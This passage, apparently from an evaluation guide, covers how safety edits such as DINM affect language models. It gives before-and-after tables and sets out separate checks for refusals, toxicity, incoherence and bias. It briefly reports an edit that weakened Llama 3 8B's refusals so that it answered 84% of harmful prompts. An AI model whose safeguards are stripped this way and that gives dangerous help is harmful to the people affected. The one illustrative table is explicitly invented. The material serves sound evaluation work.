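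Wang's group had reported some side effects of DINM two years earlier. The table's safety column shows the average share of safe replies across four variations on the harmful request used for the edit. Fluency again measures variety of wording, here in those replies. The last two columns show scores for answering trivia questions and summarising news articles.

| Model | State | Safe replies | Fluency | Trivia | Summaries |
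|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | original | 43.5% | 6.66 | 55.2 | 22.3 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | after DINM | 86.7% | 5.28 | 53.4 | 20.2 |
| Mistral 7B | original | 47.3% | 5.34 | 51.2 | 16.4 |
| Mistral 7B | after DINM | 96.8% | 4.58 | 47.5 | 13.0 |

The trivia scores show that neither model had collapsed completely, but a model might answer trivia well and still repeat itself whenever someone asks for something harmful. The fluency scores come from replies to harmful requests, and they fell in both models. The drop could come from repetition or from short refusals, which also contain less varied text than long answers. Telling the two apart requires reading the replies or running a separate check for repetition.

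Dong and colleagues wrote such a check. It flags a reply if one token dominates it, the same phrases fill most of it, or it ends in a loop. They counted both unsafe and repetitive replies as failures. By this measure, results often got worse as edits accumulated. When the group made ten edits in a row, each for a different harmful request, failures fell steadily only in Llama 2 7B. Three other models became badly repetitive, and Ministral 8B gave more unsafe replies.

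Like the entropy measure, this check would miss a collapsed model that writes word salad. Dong's group compared the classifier with human judgement and found at least 95% agreement, but they used replies from Qwen2 7B because it repeated itself the least. Agreement on readable text doesn't show that the classifier is reliable on nonsense.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because some tests look for phrases such as "I cannot help with that" and count every other reply as unsafe. The figures below are invented for a case in which someone sends 50 harmful requests to a model and reads all the replies.

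| Model | Refusals | Unsafe answers | Incoherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| After a toxicity flash | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| After an edit that weakens refusals | 15 | 35 | 0 |

The model with the toxicity flash would rank as the safest of the three under a classifier that counts only unsafe answers, but as the most dangerous under a search for refusal phrases. Describing all three models correctly requires counting incoherent replies separately.

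### What to measure before and after an edit

Refusals and offensive language need separate measurements, because a model can give dangerous help in polite words. *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (2026) gives an example, although its edit changed the model's behaviour rather than a fact. A version of Llama 3 8B with weakened refusals answered 84% of harmful prompts, but its average toxicity score was only 0.06 on Perspective API, which rates offensive language from 0 to 1.

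Bias needs a third measurement, since neither of the others would detect that a model has lost facts about one group of people. All three should use the same prompts before and after the edit, because the original model may already give unsafe or biased answers. Llama 2 7B Chat did so for more than a quarter of the questions in NicheHazardQA before any editing. The procedure below combines methods from these studies, but apparently nobody has tested it as a whole.

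Measuring refusals involves sending the model a fixed set of harmful requests and sorting the replies into refusals, unsafe answers and incoherent text. Some of the requests should be on the same topic as the edit, where Hazra's group found most of the change. Including harmless requests also helps, because otherwise a model that refuses everything after the edit would look like an improvement. With only 50 requests and an unsafe rate of about 30%, the margin of error is around plus or minus 13 percentage points, so a rise of two or three points is weak evidence of a change.

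Bias matters most when the edit concerns a person, a nationality or another social group. To test for it, evaluators can have the model describe the edited person and several similar people before and after the edit, then ask raters to compare the descriptions without telling them which came first. Factual questions about people from different groups can show whether the model has lost more knowledge about some groups than others.

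Evaluators should run the classifier for offensive text only on coherent replies and report how many replies they left out. Otherwise, a few dozen meaningless replies could lower the average score and hide an increase in insults among the rest. If most replies are incoherent, the safety scores are meaningless, and the next step is to restore the saved weights.
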